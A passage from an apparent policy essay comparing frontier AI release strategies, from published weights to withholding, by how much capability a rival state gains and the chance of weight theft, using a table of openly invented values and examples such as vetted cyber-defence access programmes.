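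Zuckerberg's point about what start-ups and universities gain from open models still holds, because the rival's total doesn't include those gains. If theft were nearly certain, closing a model would hurt them a great deal and protect very little.

### Policies between sale and secrecy

Developers and governments have mostly chosen something between general sale and complete secrecy. The table applies the same arithmetic to the main options. The fallback values are invented. The chance of theft follows the cost rule except under delayed release, where it stays at 5 per cent because a state that expects to buy the model soon has little reason to try harder to steal it.

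| Policy | Fallback value | Chance of theft | Rival ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | 100 | no theft needed | 100 |
| Access offered to the rival | 70 | 3.8% | 71.1 |
| General sale | 60 | 5% | 62.0 |
| General sale after two months | 20, then 60 | 5% | 54.4 |
| Weaker public version | 45 | 6.9% | 48.8 |
| Vetted access only | 25 | 9.4% | 32.0 |
| Withheld | 20 | 10% | 28.0 |

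Further down the table, the rival ends up with less, and the chance of theft is the same or higher. A government that worries about the rival's general progress would choose from the bottom of the table, while one that worries only about stolen weights would choose from the top.

Developers in both the United States and China have released weaker public versions of their models. Anthropic added safeguards to Fable 5. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Beijing encouraged these reductions with a draft ban on exporting AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks.

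How a developer withholds a skill affects how easily a thief can steal it. If the developer removes the skill by training, the public model's weights no longer contain it, and the full version can stay on a few guarded machines. If safeguards merely block the skill, the full model runs on the servers that answer the public, where it is as exposed to hackers as any released model. Anyone who stole the weights behind Fable 5.2, for example, would apparently also have the model behind Mythos 5.2.

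The security experts who asked Washington to lift its June order wanted defenders to have strong tools, while the officials behind the order thought Fable's safeguards were too weak. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model, so the dispute was not only about Anthropic.

In the table's delayed-release case, the model stays useful for ten months and the developer withholds it for the first two. The rival has about 24 points during the delay and 62 afterwards. It mostly loses time, which David Sacks, then a White House adviser, thought valuable when he put America's lead at six to nine months and said that "every month counts". A delay longer than the rival's catch-up time, about six and a half months on 80,000 Hours' figures, mainly denies the product to customers.

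RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes one version of this policy, an American executive order that provides for voluntary government previews of new models before anyone else sees them. Competition is the main obstacle to longer delays. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, in some cases because competitors might not stop.

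Anthropic's programme for Mythos Preview and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives approved defenders more permissive versions of its models, are both examples of vetted access. The invented fallback value is slightly higher than for a withheld model, because a rival might get into a partner's account or benefit from the flaws that partners repair. Partners add few opportunities to steal the weights as long as they only send requests to the model.

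RUSI objects that developers decide who gets access case by case, under rules that differ between companies. Commey's objection that restriction may delay defenders more than capable adversaries is also strongest here. A hospital or small business outside the approved list goes without the tool, while a foreign intelligence service can try to get in with a partner's login. Developers could leave fewer defenders without access by vetting more organisations, but each new one is another possible way in.

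**Access offered to the rival.** The Chinese think tank that requested Mythos was in effect asking for this policy, and Anthropic refused. Kevin Xu's suggestion of tolerating some distillation is similar. The policy gives the rival more than any other in the table except publication, and it produces the lowest chance of theft. Making access end after any theft could lower that chance further, because the rival would then have something to lose.

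American officials are moving in the opposite direction. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the NSA, CISA and FBI regard even the distillation that Chinese companies already do as an attack. Supervised access would make distillation easier to detect but would not prevent it. A narrower offer might be more acceptable, such as letting Chinese defenders use a model, under the developer's supervision, to find software flaws in their own hospitals and power stations. But the same search can find flaws in anyone's software, and a defender who finds one in a widely used program can pass it to a hacker.
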